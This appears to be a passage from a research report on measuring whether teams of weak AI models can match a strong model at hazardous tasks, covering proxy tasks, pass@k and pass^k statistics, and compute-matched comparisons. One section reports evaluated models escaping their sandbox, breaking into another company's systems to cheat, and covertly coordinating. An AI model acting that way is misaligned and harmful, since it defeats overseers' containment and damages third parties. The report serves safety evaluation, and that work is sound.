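For AI research, a convenient proxy is training a small language model to a set accuracy as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. For persuasion, a model can try to persuade volunteers to donate part of their payment to charity. The table gives rough judgements of both proxies.

| Criterion | Faster training of a small model | Appeals for a charity |
|---|---|---|
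| Dependence between steps | Moderate: improvements build on each other, but a team can try many separately | Low: each conversation stands alone |
| Global context | Moderate: changes interact | Low, unless later appeals have to use lessons from earlier ones |
| Tacit skill | Some, in judging which idea deserves a long run | Some, in judging how a person is reacting |
| Verifier | Fast and exact | Slow: needs a comparison group that gets no appeal |
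| Adjustable length | Good: set a harder target | Good: extend one conversation to a campaign of weeks |
| Room below the ceiling | Good at first, less as the gains run out | Unclear: nobody knows the most that people would give |
| Absence from training data | Poor: enthusiasts publish fast methods | Good with a new charity and new volunteers |

The training task is easier to split among weak models than most research because it has a good verifier, so a team can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever works. Much of research is deciding which experiment is worth weeks of work, and in Reilly and colleagues' tasks, agents met only 21% of the criteria that required choosing or ranking, compared with 47% of those that required identifying something. A better proxy would give the team an unpublished research question and a budget for only a few experiments, and have researchers judge the conclusions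 without knowing which system produced them.

Charity appeals have the opposite fault as a proxy for a coordinated influence campaign, because they test persuasion one conversation at a time. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes the related point that AI can produce propaganda at scale but still lack the audience needed for political influence. Experimenters could make the conversations depend more on one another by letting volunteers talk among themselves, so that the team of models has to keep its story consistent and respond to objections that spread. The volunteers should consent beforehand and learn afterwards how the experiment tried to influence them.

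### Testing the proxy against a more realistic task

Before relying on a proxy, experimenters should check that it ranks systems as more realistic tasks do. They could run four single models and four teams of models on both the proxy and a few realistic but safe tasks, such as a lifelike network built by security professionals or a harmless procedure in a real laboratory. Eight systems make 28 pairs. If the proxy and the realistic tasks rank 25 pairs in the same order and 3 in opposite orders, Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is (25 − 3)/28, or about 0.79. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means reversed ones.

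The proxy can still make the most important error when overall agreement is high. Of the 28 pairs, 16 compare a single model with a team. If all three disagreements are among those 16, with the team winning on the proxy but losing on the realistic task each time, the proxy may be easier to divide among models than the real work. Experimenters should therefore report the results for those 16 pairs separately.

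The four models in RangeBench rank in the same order after one target as after three, and at every level of information. This suggests that a short task may be enough to rank single models, though the uncertainty is too large to be sure of the order, and none of the systems tested was a team of models. But Kimi-K3's success rate was 1.7 times GPT-5.6-Luna's on the first target and 2.4 times on all three, so a proxy can rank models correctly and still give a poor estimate of how much strength matters.

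Realistic tests are slow. Setting up the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, although its cost of $1.9 million was comparable to that of a leading biology benchmark. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes running randomised trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. It also warns that such trials may understate what models can do, because participants can be slow to learn how to use the models. To validate a proxy for decomposition, a trial would also have to include teams of models, which the laboratory trial did not set out to compare.

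### Handling the experiments and publishing the results

A harmless task can still lead to harm if the models escape the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models had used shared infrastructure to coordinate weeks earlier, and agents rebuilt the channel within days of OpenAI's repair. This risk applies directly to experiments on composite systems, which have to let models communicate. Experimenters should route all messages through one channel that they record and can shut off, and they should also watch for other channels.

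Jiang and colleagues ran their ranges on isolated networks with invented passwords and no outside targets, and they blocked undeclared downloads. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot and should not perfectly reproduce real high-stakes settings. Experimenters should accept some loss of realism and report it with their results.

Outside experts should review the work before it starts, after the pilot and again before publication. Hong and colleagues had approval from an ethics board. A separate group of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. The review after the pilot matters more for decomposition than for most experiments, because a team of weak models may be much more capable than expected. If that happens, the experimenters should stop and get advice before improving the team further.

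A published report can safely give success rates, budgets, the strength of the component models, a general description of how the team was organised, and the stage at which attempts failed. Jiang and colleagues put attack instructions and raw records through a security review and may edit or withhold them. In a decomposition experiment, the software that coordinates the team needs the same care even if the proxy task was harmless, because software that lets ten weak models repair billing programs might also let them attack a network, and anyone could combine it with freely downloadable models. The experimenters can publish only a general description of the software and give an independent group restricted access to it to rerun the experiment.

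## Defining success: one success or reliable success

The form for the billing experiment allows one submitted repair per program. With no change in ability, a team would score higher if it could submit ten repairs and count the program as fixed when any of them worked, and lower if it had to repair the same program correctly in three separate runs. Anyone who claims that weak models can do a task has to choose between these definitions of success, and the right choice depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for an attacker.

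Let p be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, which researchers call pass@1. Then pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.3 of success, ten attempts include at least one success 97% of the time, while three attempts all succeed only 2.7% of the time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, to measure how reliably AI agents handle requests from simulated customers. GPT-4o, a leading model then, succeeded on under half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

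For a composite system, an attempt should mean one full run of the team from a clean start. Suppose ten components each try the whole repair separately, and a program submits whichever repair passes a test. The team has made one attempt, but its success rate may be no better than a single component's pass@10. Experimenters can check this by giving one component ten attempts and the same test.

Published scores for cyber offence mix these measures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, and its appendix explains how each is scored. AISI's security puzzles use pass@1. For SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's set of 405 exploited smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), Epoch uses pass@8. OpenAI reports pass@12 on its security puzzles and pass@16 on its cyber ranges. The table shows the scores of a hypothetical system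 with a 10% chance of success on every attempt at every task.

| Benchmark | Measure | Score of the imaginary system |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's security puzzles | pass@1 | 10% |
| SCONE-Bench | pass@8 | 57% |
| OpenAI's security puzzles | pass@12 | 72% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | pass@16 | 81% |

OpenAI runs each puzzle 16 times and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If this means the best 12 of the 16 runs, the measure is equivalent to pass@16, because any success would be among the best 12. The number of attempts matters little when Epoch compares models that had the same number on the same benchmark, but it would matter a great deal if someone compared a team's pass@16 with a strong model's pass@1.

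### When the formulas fail

Both formulas apply to a single task. Suppose a team repairs 30 of 100 billing programs in one run each. If it has a 30% chance on every program, its pass@10 is 97% and its pass^3 is 2.7%. If it always repairs the same 30 and never the other 70, both are 30%. One run per program can't distinguish these cases. Most benchmarks fall in between, so putting the average success rate into the formulas overstates pass@k and understates pass^k.

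The effect can be large. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that on any one mathematics problem, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. But success across a whole benchmark improved much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates stayed unsolved through many attempts. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing all k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts. If every task instead had a success rate of 50%, that chance would be 0.1%.

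Attempts at the same task can also fail together. Suppose a team succeeds 60% of the time with half of all reasonable prompt wordings and never with the other half. If the experimenters pick a new wording at random for each attempt, p is 0.3 and the formulas hold. If they use one wording throughout, ten attempts include a success only about half the time, and three attempts all succeed 10.8% of the time instead of 2.7%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that correlation between runs often makes pass^k differ from pᵏ. Attempts also become correlated when components read notes from earlier ones, so each attempt should start with an empty log.

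To allow for unequal difficulty, experimenters can estimate pass@k for each task separately and then average. If c of n recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible sets of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success. Three successes in ten attempts give a pass@5 of 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the simple formula gives 83%, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the estimator, shows that this shortcut consistently gives too low a figure.

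The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). It is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, for an estimated pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. With ten runs and k = 8, the estimate can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Experimenters therefore need many more runs than k, or enough tasks for the errors to average out.

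### Which measure fits which threat

One success is enough for an attacker who can make many attempts unnoticed and check each result. For example, somebody searching downloaded source code for flaws can try thousands of times in private and test each suspected flaw on their own machine. Pass@k with a large k is the right measure in such cases. Even a pass@1 of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

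Reliability matters when a failure alerts a defender, uses up materials or ends the operation. Someone who has enough of a scarce material for two attempts is limited to pass@2, however much computing power they can afford. The right measure is pass^k when someone needs several successes and cannot repeat a failed attempt.

Most threats probably fall between these extremes, since some failures cost nothing and others end everything. So it makes sense to measure a third thing, the probability of succeeding before the first costly failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, fails at serious cost with probability f, and otherwise fails harmlessly. With unlimited independent attempts, the probability is

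s / (s + f).

If a system can keep trying until it either succeeds or raises the alarm, one that succeeds on 30% of attempts and raises the alarm on another 30% will succeed first half the time. A system that succeeds on only 2% of attempts but raises the alarm on 0.1% will succeed first 95% of the time, though it needs about 48 attempts on average. Pass@1 would rank the less dangerous system first. A team of weak models that mostly fails without raising the alarm could therefore be a bigger threat than a strong model whose mistakes are easily detected.

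Testers can measure this only where failures have consequences. No security team responded to the models on Zero Energy, so even a perfect record there doesn't show how often they would have alerted one. Testers could add a simulated defender who ends the run after an alarm, or limit how many times a team may use each material.

I expect any single measure to mislead some readers, so experimenters should report pass@k and pass^k, with k stated, along with success before the first serious failure. They should also publish the number of successes on each task so that readers can calculate other values. In the billing experiment, five runs on each of the 100 programs would give pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5. A repair that corrupts customer records could count as a serious failure.

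### Many attempts need a verifier

A 97% chance that at least one of ten repairs works is useful only to someone who can tell which one works. If the team has to choose among the ten at random, its success rate is 30% again.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts helped models, with and without a good way to check answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with automatic tests, an open model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system then available solved 43% in one attempt. On a set of mathematics problems, a small Llama model produced the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. But the researchers had no automatic test to pick out the right answers. They tried choosing the most common answer and having another model score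 the answers. With these methods, the largest gain from increasing the attempts from 100 to 10,000 was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

Retrying also can't help a model that never succeeds. Pythia, a family of older models, solved none of the problems in a programming contest set, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Automatic tests can accept wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) collected solutions that had passed the standard tests for short programming tasks, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted solutions were wrong.

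This limits what retrying can achieve. Let s now be the probability that an attempt is correct, and f the probability that it is wrong but passes the test. If every correct solution passes, the first accepted solution is correct with probability s/(s + f), however many attempts the model has. The formula is the same as for costly failures because accepting a wrong answer ends the search. With s at 10% and f at 5%, the limit is 67%, so a strong model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt will still succeed more often, no matter how many attempts the weak model gets. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When they also subtracted points for wrong answers that passed, the best number of attempts was often under ten, and sometimes zero.

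However, the ceiling depends on the test as well as the model. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and it would disappear with a proof checker, which accepts no wrong proofs. An attacker who can try an attack on a private copy of the target also has a very good verifier. So the finding is a serious objection to repeated attempts only where checks are weak. It also suggests that the 56% on SWE-bench Lite may be too high, because the same tests selected the repairs and scored them. Experimenters should score a team with stricter tests than the ones it can use while it works.

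False positives do the most damage in a search for something rare. Suppose a team of weak models checks 35,000 files, of which 10 contain a real fault. It flags 90% of the faulty files and 5% of the sound ones. It finds 9 of the 10 faults but also flags about 1,750 of the 34,990 sound files, so only about one report in 195 is real. At half an hour per report, a person would need about 880 hours to check them all. For half of the reports to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.03%.

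More attempts can make this worse. If the team checks every file ten times and reports any file flagged at least once, it reports about 14,000 sound files, assuming that the errors are independent. Reporting only files that fail each of three independent checks works better, leaving about 7 real faults and 4 false alarms. But copies of one model share weaknesses, so the real improvement would probably be much smaller.

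Curl, a library for transferring data, has been heavily audited and has few faults left to find. According to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos Preview's search of it produced one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. The maintainers still thought the model produced few false positives. Epoch attributes this partly to the model's skill at building working exploits, which confirm that a suspected flaw is real. A weak model that notices a suspicious line but can't build the exploit lacks this check, so its team needs another way to confirm the flaw.

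### How reliable agents are now

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They also reworded instructions and made tools fail. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run.

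Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, but their score for consistent outcomes counts consistent failure as well as consistent success. The score is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on each task, so a model that always fails gets a perfect score. Someone assembling a team of weak models wants components that consistently succeed, which pass^k measures.

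The gap between occasional and reliable success also varies with the type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% at least once in three attempts, but only 31% all three times. It solved none of the tasks in another group of 18. GPT-6 Astra's two scores were equal on a third group, so it solved each of those tasks either every time or never.

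*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent always, sometimes or never solves them over repeated runs. The same categories are useful for comparing a team of models with its components. A team can raise its average success rate by reliably solving tasks that its components solve only sometimes, or by solving tasks that they never solve. Both could matter to an attacker, but only the second suggests that the team can do something its components can't.

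*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares a single open model before and after extra training on about 500 business tasks. Training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions scored almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Dividing work among models could have the same effect, and an experiment that reported only pass@1 would not reveal this.

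### How many runs are enough

Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower, one of AISI's cyber ranges, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model AISI tested finished it. The 95% Wilson interval for Mythos Preview's true success rate is about 11% to 60%. Across that range, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) runs from 68% to almost 100%, and the chance that three attempts all succeed (pass^3) runs from 0.1% to 22%.

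Ten failures in ten runs don't show that a model can't do the task. A success rate of p produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of roughly 3/n. For ten runs the exact bound is 26%, and a model at that bound would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next ten attempts. It takes about 300 straight failures to bring the bound down to 1%, and a model with a 1% success rate would still almost certainly succeed at least once if an attacker made a thousand private attempts. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a common method of calculating error bars gives an error of zero when every run fails, which can be mistaken for certainty.

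Comparisons need even more runs. If Mythos Preview and one of the other models were equally good and had three successes between them in twenty runs, Mythos Preview would have all three about 11% of the time by chance. Several other models also had no successes, which strengthens the case that Mythos Preview really is better. But an experimenter who compares one team with one strong model doesn't have that extra evidence.

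Running each task more times reduces the error from luck within each task, but not the error from which tasks the experimenters happened to choose. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error for performance on similar tasks was 7.3 points, because the model had faced only 20 different tasks. A sensible plan is to use as many tasks as possible, with just enough runs on each to measure the chosen k.

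*Don't Pass@k* (2025) argues that rankings by pass@k are often unstable when trials are few, and recommends reporting an estimate of each model's underlying success rate with a range around it. This is good advice for rankings, but evaluations still need pass@k, also reported with a range, when the threat is an attacker with many attempts.

### Estimating rare successes

An experimenter who makes 16 runs per task may want to know what would happen in 1,000. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n runs per task generally determine pass@k for a population of tasks only up to k = n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. The 100 billing programs are the simplest case. With one run on each, 30 successes could mean a 30% chance on every program, or certain success on 30 programs and no chance on the rest. Singh and Singh also used public data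 with 10,000 attempts per problem to work out what 16 attempts would have shown. Across four sets of results, the highest possible value for the chance of failing all 1,000 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest.

Researchers can still make a forecast if they assume how success rates vary across tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by fitting a standard family of curves. The forecast's accuracy depends on that assumption. In one of Singh and Singh's comparisons, a similar fit understated the remaining failures on school mathematics problems by a factor of at least 85.

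*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts across different requests instead of repeated attempts. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that had refused a few hundred dangerous requests would comply with one among many thousands. They measured the probability of a harmful answer to each request, however small, and extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities. If Q(n) is the probability of a harmful answer that only one request in n exceeds, then −log(−log Q(n)) should rise in roughly a straight line with log n. A line fitted to a test of 1,000 requests therefore gives a forecast for 100,000.

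Researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. That is impressive for such rare events, but a factor of ten can be the difference between a negligible risk and a serious one. Across all their tests of this kind, 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also had some success predicting risks from unseen requests, using 30% of a set of 7,725 to forecast the rest.

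These forecasts rest on strong assumptions. They assume that later requests will resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will send different ones. They also assume that the line stays straight beyond the data, and its slope depends on only ten values. Jones, Tong and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular model may receive billions of requests.

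Teams of models are harder to forecast. Most of the tests by Jones, Tong and colleagues used the probability of a specific short answer, which they could calculate directly from the model. A team that works for hours on an intrusion produces only a success or a failure, so measuring a one-in-a-thousand success rate takes thousands of runs. If the task has three stages and the team passes each one 10% of the time, experimenters could estimate each stage's success rate with a few hundred runs and multiply the results. But the runs for each later stage have to start from the team's own output in the previous stage, including any mistakes.

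## Matching compute between many weak models and one strong model

Suppose a weak model repairs a billing program in 10% of its attempts and a strong model does so in 70%. Twenty attempts by the weak model include at least one good repair 88% of the time. If a test can pick out the good repair, a team that makes twenty calls to the weak model could beat one call to the strong model just by making more attempts, even if the team's members never exchanged a message.

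The bias can also favor the strong model. If the strong model is forty times the size of the weak one and all calls are equally long, twenty calls to the weak model take only half the computation of one call to the strong model. An experimenter who gave both sides the same number of calls would give the team of weak models a fortieth of the strong model's computation.

### Choosing what to count

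Experimenters can count at least seven things, and each of them favours one side in some comparisons.

| Unit | Where it fits | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | A service limits the number of requests | A call can be 50 tokens or 50,000, to a small model or a large one |
| Tokens | Both sides use the same model | A large model does far more work per token |
| Reasoning tokens | The question is how much a system thinks before it answers | They leave out reading, and team members read each other's messages |
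| Arithmetic operations | Someone runs downloaded models on their own hardware | The count requires the model's size and ignores idle hardware |
| Dollars | Someone buys access to models | Prices include profit margins and change often |
| Elapsed time | The work has to finish before somebody notices it | A team working in parallel looks cheap however much hardware it occupies |
| Tool use | Tests, searches or attempts on the target are scarce | One run of a good test can be worth thousands of tokens |

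For inference, which means running a model that somebody has already trained, a standard approximation is

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and these are called the active parameters. The factor of 2 is there because each active parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 200 billion active parameters that processes a million tokens performs about 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁶ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A model with 5 billion active parameters could process 40 million tokens with the same number of operations. The form for the billing experiment allows the team 20 million tokens per program, and the same compute would cover only 500,000 tokens for the larger model.

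The approximation leaves out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which matters when a model is processing a very long text. It also overstates the compute used for text that a model reads repeatedly, because software can often store and reuse the results of earlier processing. Experimenters should therefore report reused tokens separately.

Elapsed time is hard to predict from a model's size. *AgentCollab* (2026) notes that small models finish each step faster but often need more rounds to complete a task. The team it describes hands difficult steps to a large model. For a mixed team like this, experimenters have to calculate each component's operations and add them up.

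### When the strong model's size is secret

Developers often don't disclose the size of closed models, and outside estimates are rough. Epoch AI estimates size from a model's speed and price, with an uncertainty of at least a factor of two, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Ellis, Wang and colleagues tested a different method on 32 open models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). With only the kind of restricted access that closed models offer, they estimated parameter counts to within 53% for models above 3 billion parameters.

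*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) calculates a lower limit on a model's total parameters from how accurately it continues famous texts. But compute depends on active parameters, which can be far fewer. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters and uses only about 3 billion for each token. Benchmark scores are an even worse guide to size, because small models keep improving. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tasks.

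The simplest solution is to use an open model of known size as the strong baseline. If only a closed model is strong enough, experimenters can match spending and also test the team with the token budgets implied by the low and high ends of a plausible size range. For example, if the closed model has between 100 and 400 billion active parameters and each component model has 5 billion, the team needs between 20 and 80 times the strong model's tokens to match its compute. If the team wins with 20 times the tokens or loses with 80 times, the result holds for any size in the range. If it wins only with more than 20 times, it hasn't clearly won at equal compute.

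### PACE

*PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation; Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) extends this reasoning to several resources at once. Experimenters record six resources for both the team and the single-model baseline: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools and verifiers. They compare the resources one at a time and never add them together. Before seeing any results, they declare which resources they will match. They also state whether they controlled each resource, matched it approximately, only measured it, or did not report it.

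PACE sorts comparisons into four categories by what the team faced.

| Category | Baseline | What a win by the team leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A | One answer from a single model, which picks the likeliest token at each step (a greedy answer) | Whether the team won only by spending more |
| B | Several independent answers, usually combined by a vote | Whether the team used more tokens, time or money than the voters |
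| C | A single-model method under the same limit on a named resource | Whether the team would win under other limits or on other resources |
| D | Single-model results over a range of budgets | Whether the two sides also differed in something the curve doesn't measure |

Under a directional rule, the team shows a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. The test rules out a gain only if the baseline did at least as well while using no more of any resource than the team. If the team won with more resources, or lost with fewer, the result is undetermined. This rule is easier to satisfy than exact equality, which is almost impossible to arrange across six resources. A gain shows only that the team beat that particular baseline, because a better single-model method might have beaten the team.

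PACE also gives a formula for how many independent answers cost as many tokens as a debate. Let K agents debate for T rounds, and suppose that a prompt takes c tokens and an answer takes ℓ, so one independent answer costs c + ℓ. The debate makes KT calls, which cost KT(c + ℓ). In every round after the first, each of the K agents also reads the latest messages of the K − 1 others, at ℓ tokens each, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ. Dividing the total by the cost of one answer gives

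k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ).

With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5 (prompts and answers of equal length), k = 10 + 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20. If prompts and answers are 500 tokens each, the ten calls use 10,000 tokens and reading the other agents' messages uses another 10,000. That total is enough for 20 independent answers at 1,000 tokens each, including the prompt. Comparing this debate with a vote over five answers, one per agent, would therefore give the debate four times as many tokens as the vote.

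Compute use grows faster if the agents reread the whole discussion. Five rounds among five agents use the compute of 65 answers when each agent reads only the latest messages, and that of 150 when the software repeats all of every agent's earlier messages in each round.

The formula assumes that both sides use the same model. If the debaters have 5 billion active parameters and the baseline has 200 billion, the debaters' 20 answers' worth of tokens takes as much compute as half an answer from the baseline. Giving the baseline one call would therefore be unfair to it if both sides used the same model, but here it would be unfair to the debaters, who would have half as much compute.

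### What the PACE audit found

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these categories to 516 team configurations from nine published studies. On average, the teams scored 3.2 percentage points below a greedy answer, 5.1 points below sampled baselines and 1.2 points below baselines with a matched resource. The teams did no better than the baseline in 74% of comparisons with sampled or matched baselines.

The choice of baseline changed many results. A team beat a greedy answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them it tied with or lost to independent samples. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the greedy answer were clearly larger than expected by chance, so many of the apparent gains were probably noise.

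In one of the nine studies, by Choi, Zhu and Li, for example, one run scored 67.0% on average over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%. A vote over the five agents' first answers, taken before any discussion, scored 74.7%. The vote must have used less compute than the debate, since the debate included those answers, so under the directional rule the result rules out a gain from debating.

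The audit shows that weak baselines make teams look better than they are, but its averages can't be used to estimate how often teams help in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five of the nine studies without a formal search, six of the nine were themselves sceptical audits, and one paper supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Only two studies are in the matched-resources category, including Kim and colleagues' work on scaling agent systems.

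*PACE* also reports a new experiment in which five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated 250 exam questions for three rounds. They answered 56.7% correctly and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The debaters also ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. (A separate experiment split the evidence among the agents.)

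### Teams of copies at equal budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five team designs, giving each the same number of reasoning tokens. The questions required linking several facts. The paper tested four models at six limits, from 100 to 10,000 reasoning tokens for the whole system. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every limit except 100, which was too low for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, it averaged 41.8%, compared with 38.8% for debate, the best team design. At 10,000, the gap had almost closed, with the single agent at 42.6% and the best team at 42.3%.

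The limits, if anything, favoured the teams. They excluded prompts, so reading messages did not count towards them, and they capped use without forcing it to be equal. At the 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly twice as much reasoning when it worked as a sequential team as it did alone. Some of the results described as "statistically tied" still had sizeable gaps. On one question set, debate among copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the plain single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up, with 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000. Prompting the single agent to think for longer raised its score to 45.5%. Tran and Kiela also found that a team could do better when they corrupted much of the text, which makes it harder for one agent to keep track of what is relevant.

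Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic, all running the same 7-billion-parameter model. They tuned both sides' prompts automatically and allowed each side the same number of calls during tuning. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed, a difference that chance could easily explain.

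However, the team and the single agent made equal numbers of calls only during tuning. In the test, the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0. The team scored slightly higher but used more resources, so the main result is undetermined under PACE's rule. The sample is also small, and a rough 95% range for the team's advantage runs from −4 to +7 percentage points. Stronger evidence comes from a second version, in which the team could make two to three times as many calls during tuning and both scored 73.9%. On a shopping benchmark, the team made more calls than the single agent but scored lower, though that difference could also be due to chance.

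The most informative design of this kind is the equal-budget ladder in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The method divides the number of tokens a team writes by the average number one independent agent writes. The result, n, is the number of independent agents that could run on the team's token budget. The team has to beat one agent, then a majority vote of n agents, and then their pass@n, the share of problems that at least one of them solves. No method of choosing among the independent answers can score higher than pass@n, so a team that does must have produced right answers through what its members exchanged.

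When every member saw the whole problem, three established team designs failed to beat the vote on any of six benchmarks. The only design that beat the vote relied on a stronger component, a 27-billion-parameter model that chose among answers from 9-billion-parameter members. Four copies of a 27-billion-parameter model did not beat one copy on difficult science questions.

The results were very different when no agent could see all the information. In one test, each of four agents held part of the decisive facts, and the facts they all shared pointed to a wrong answer. Agents that forwarded their own facts were right 95.9% of the time and used as much compute as 6.2 independent agents, whose pass@n was about 65%. In another test, the answer was spread across more documents than one agent could read. Three agents that read the documents and a fourth that combined their findings scored 93.0%,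 and the agents still scored 86.1% when the model itself wrote the instructions for dividing the work. Groups that had to organise themselves during the first test were less efficient, using as much compute as 21 independent agents, about two thirds of it on coordination.

Two features make the team's results look better than they otherwise would. He and colleagues count only the tokens that agents write, so here too, reading messages doesn't count toward the budget. And in the test with divided facts, each independent agent had only its own share. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94.2%, almost the same as the team. Exchanging facts therefore made up for dividing them, which matters if a real task forces the division.

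These experiments mostly compare a model with copies of itself, so they can't show whether weak models can replace a strong one. Tran and Kiela's tables allow one such comparison, which they didn't make themselves. With a limit of 500 reasoning tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, outscored every team of Gemini 2.5 Flash copies at any limit up to 10,000. The best Flash team reached 56.4% on one question set and 35.5% on the other, compared with 60.0% and 39.1% for Pro. Google keeps the sizes of both models secret, so nobody outside the company can convert these token limits into operations. The questions also depend on factual knowledge, and copies of a model that lacks a fact can't supply it to one another.

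### An 8B team against a 32B model

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of Qwen3-8B models with a single Qwen3-32B model. These are open models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. One 8B model planned the work and passed web searches, programming and file reading to three 8B sub-agents, which couldn't talk to each other. The 32B model used the same tools directly. In the main comparison, the planner and the 32B model could write out their reasoning before acting.

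| Benchmark | Questions | One 8B model with tools | 8B team | One 32B model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 165 | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (linking several facts) | 200 | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 200 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

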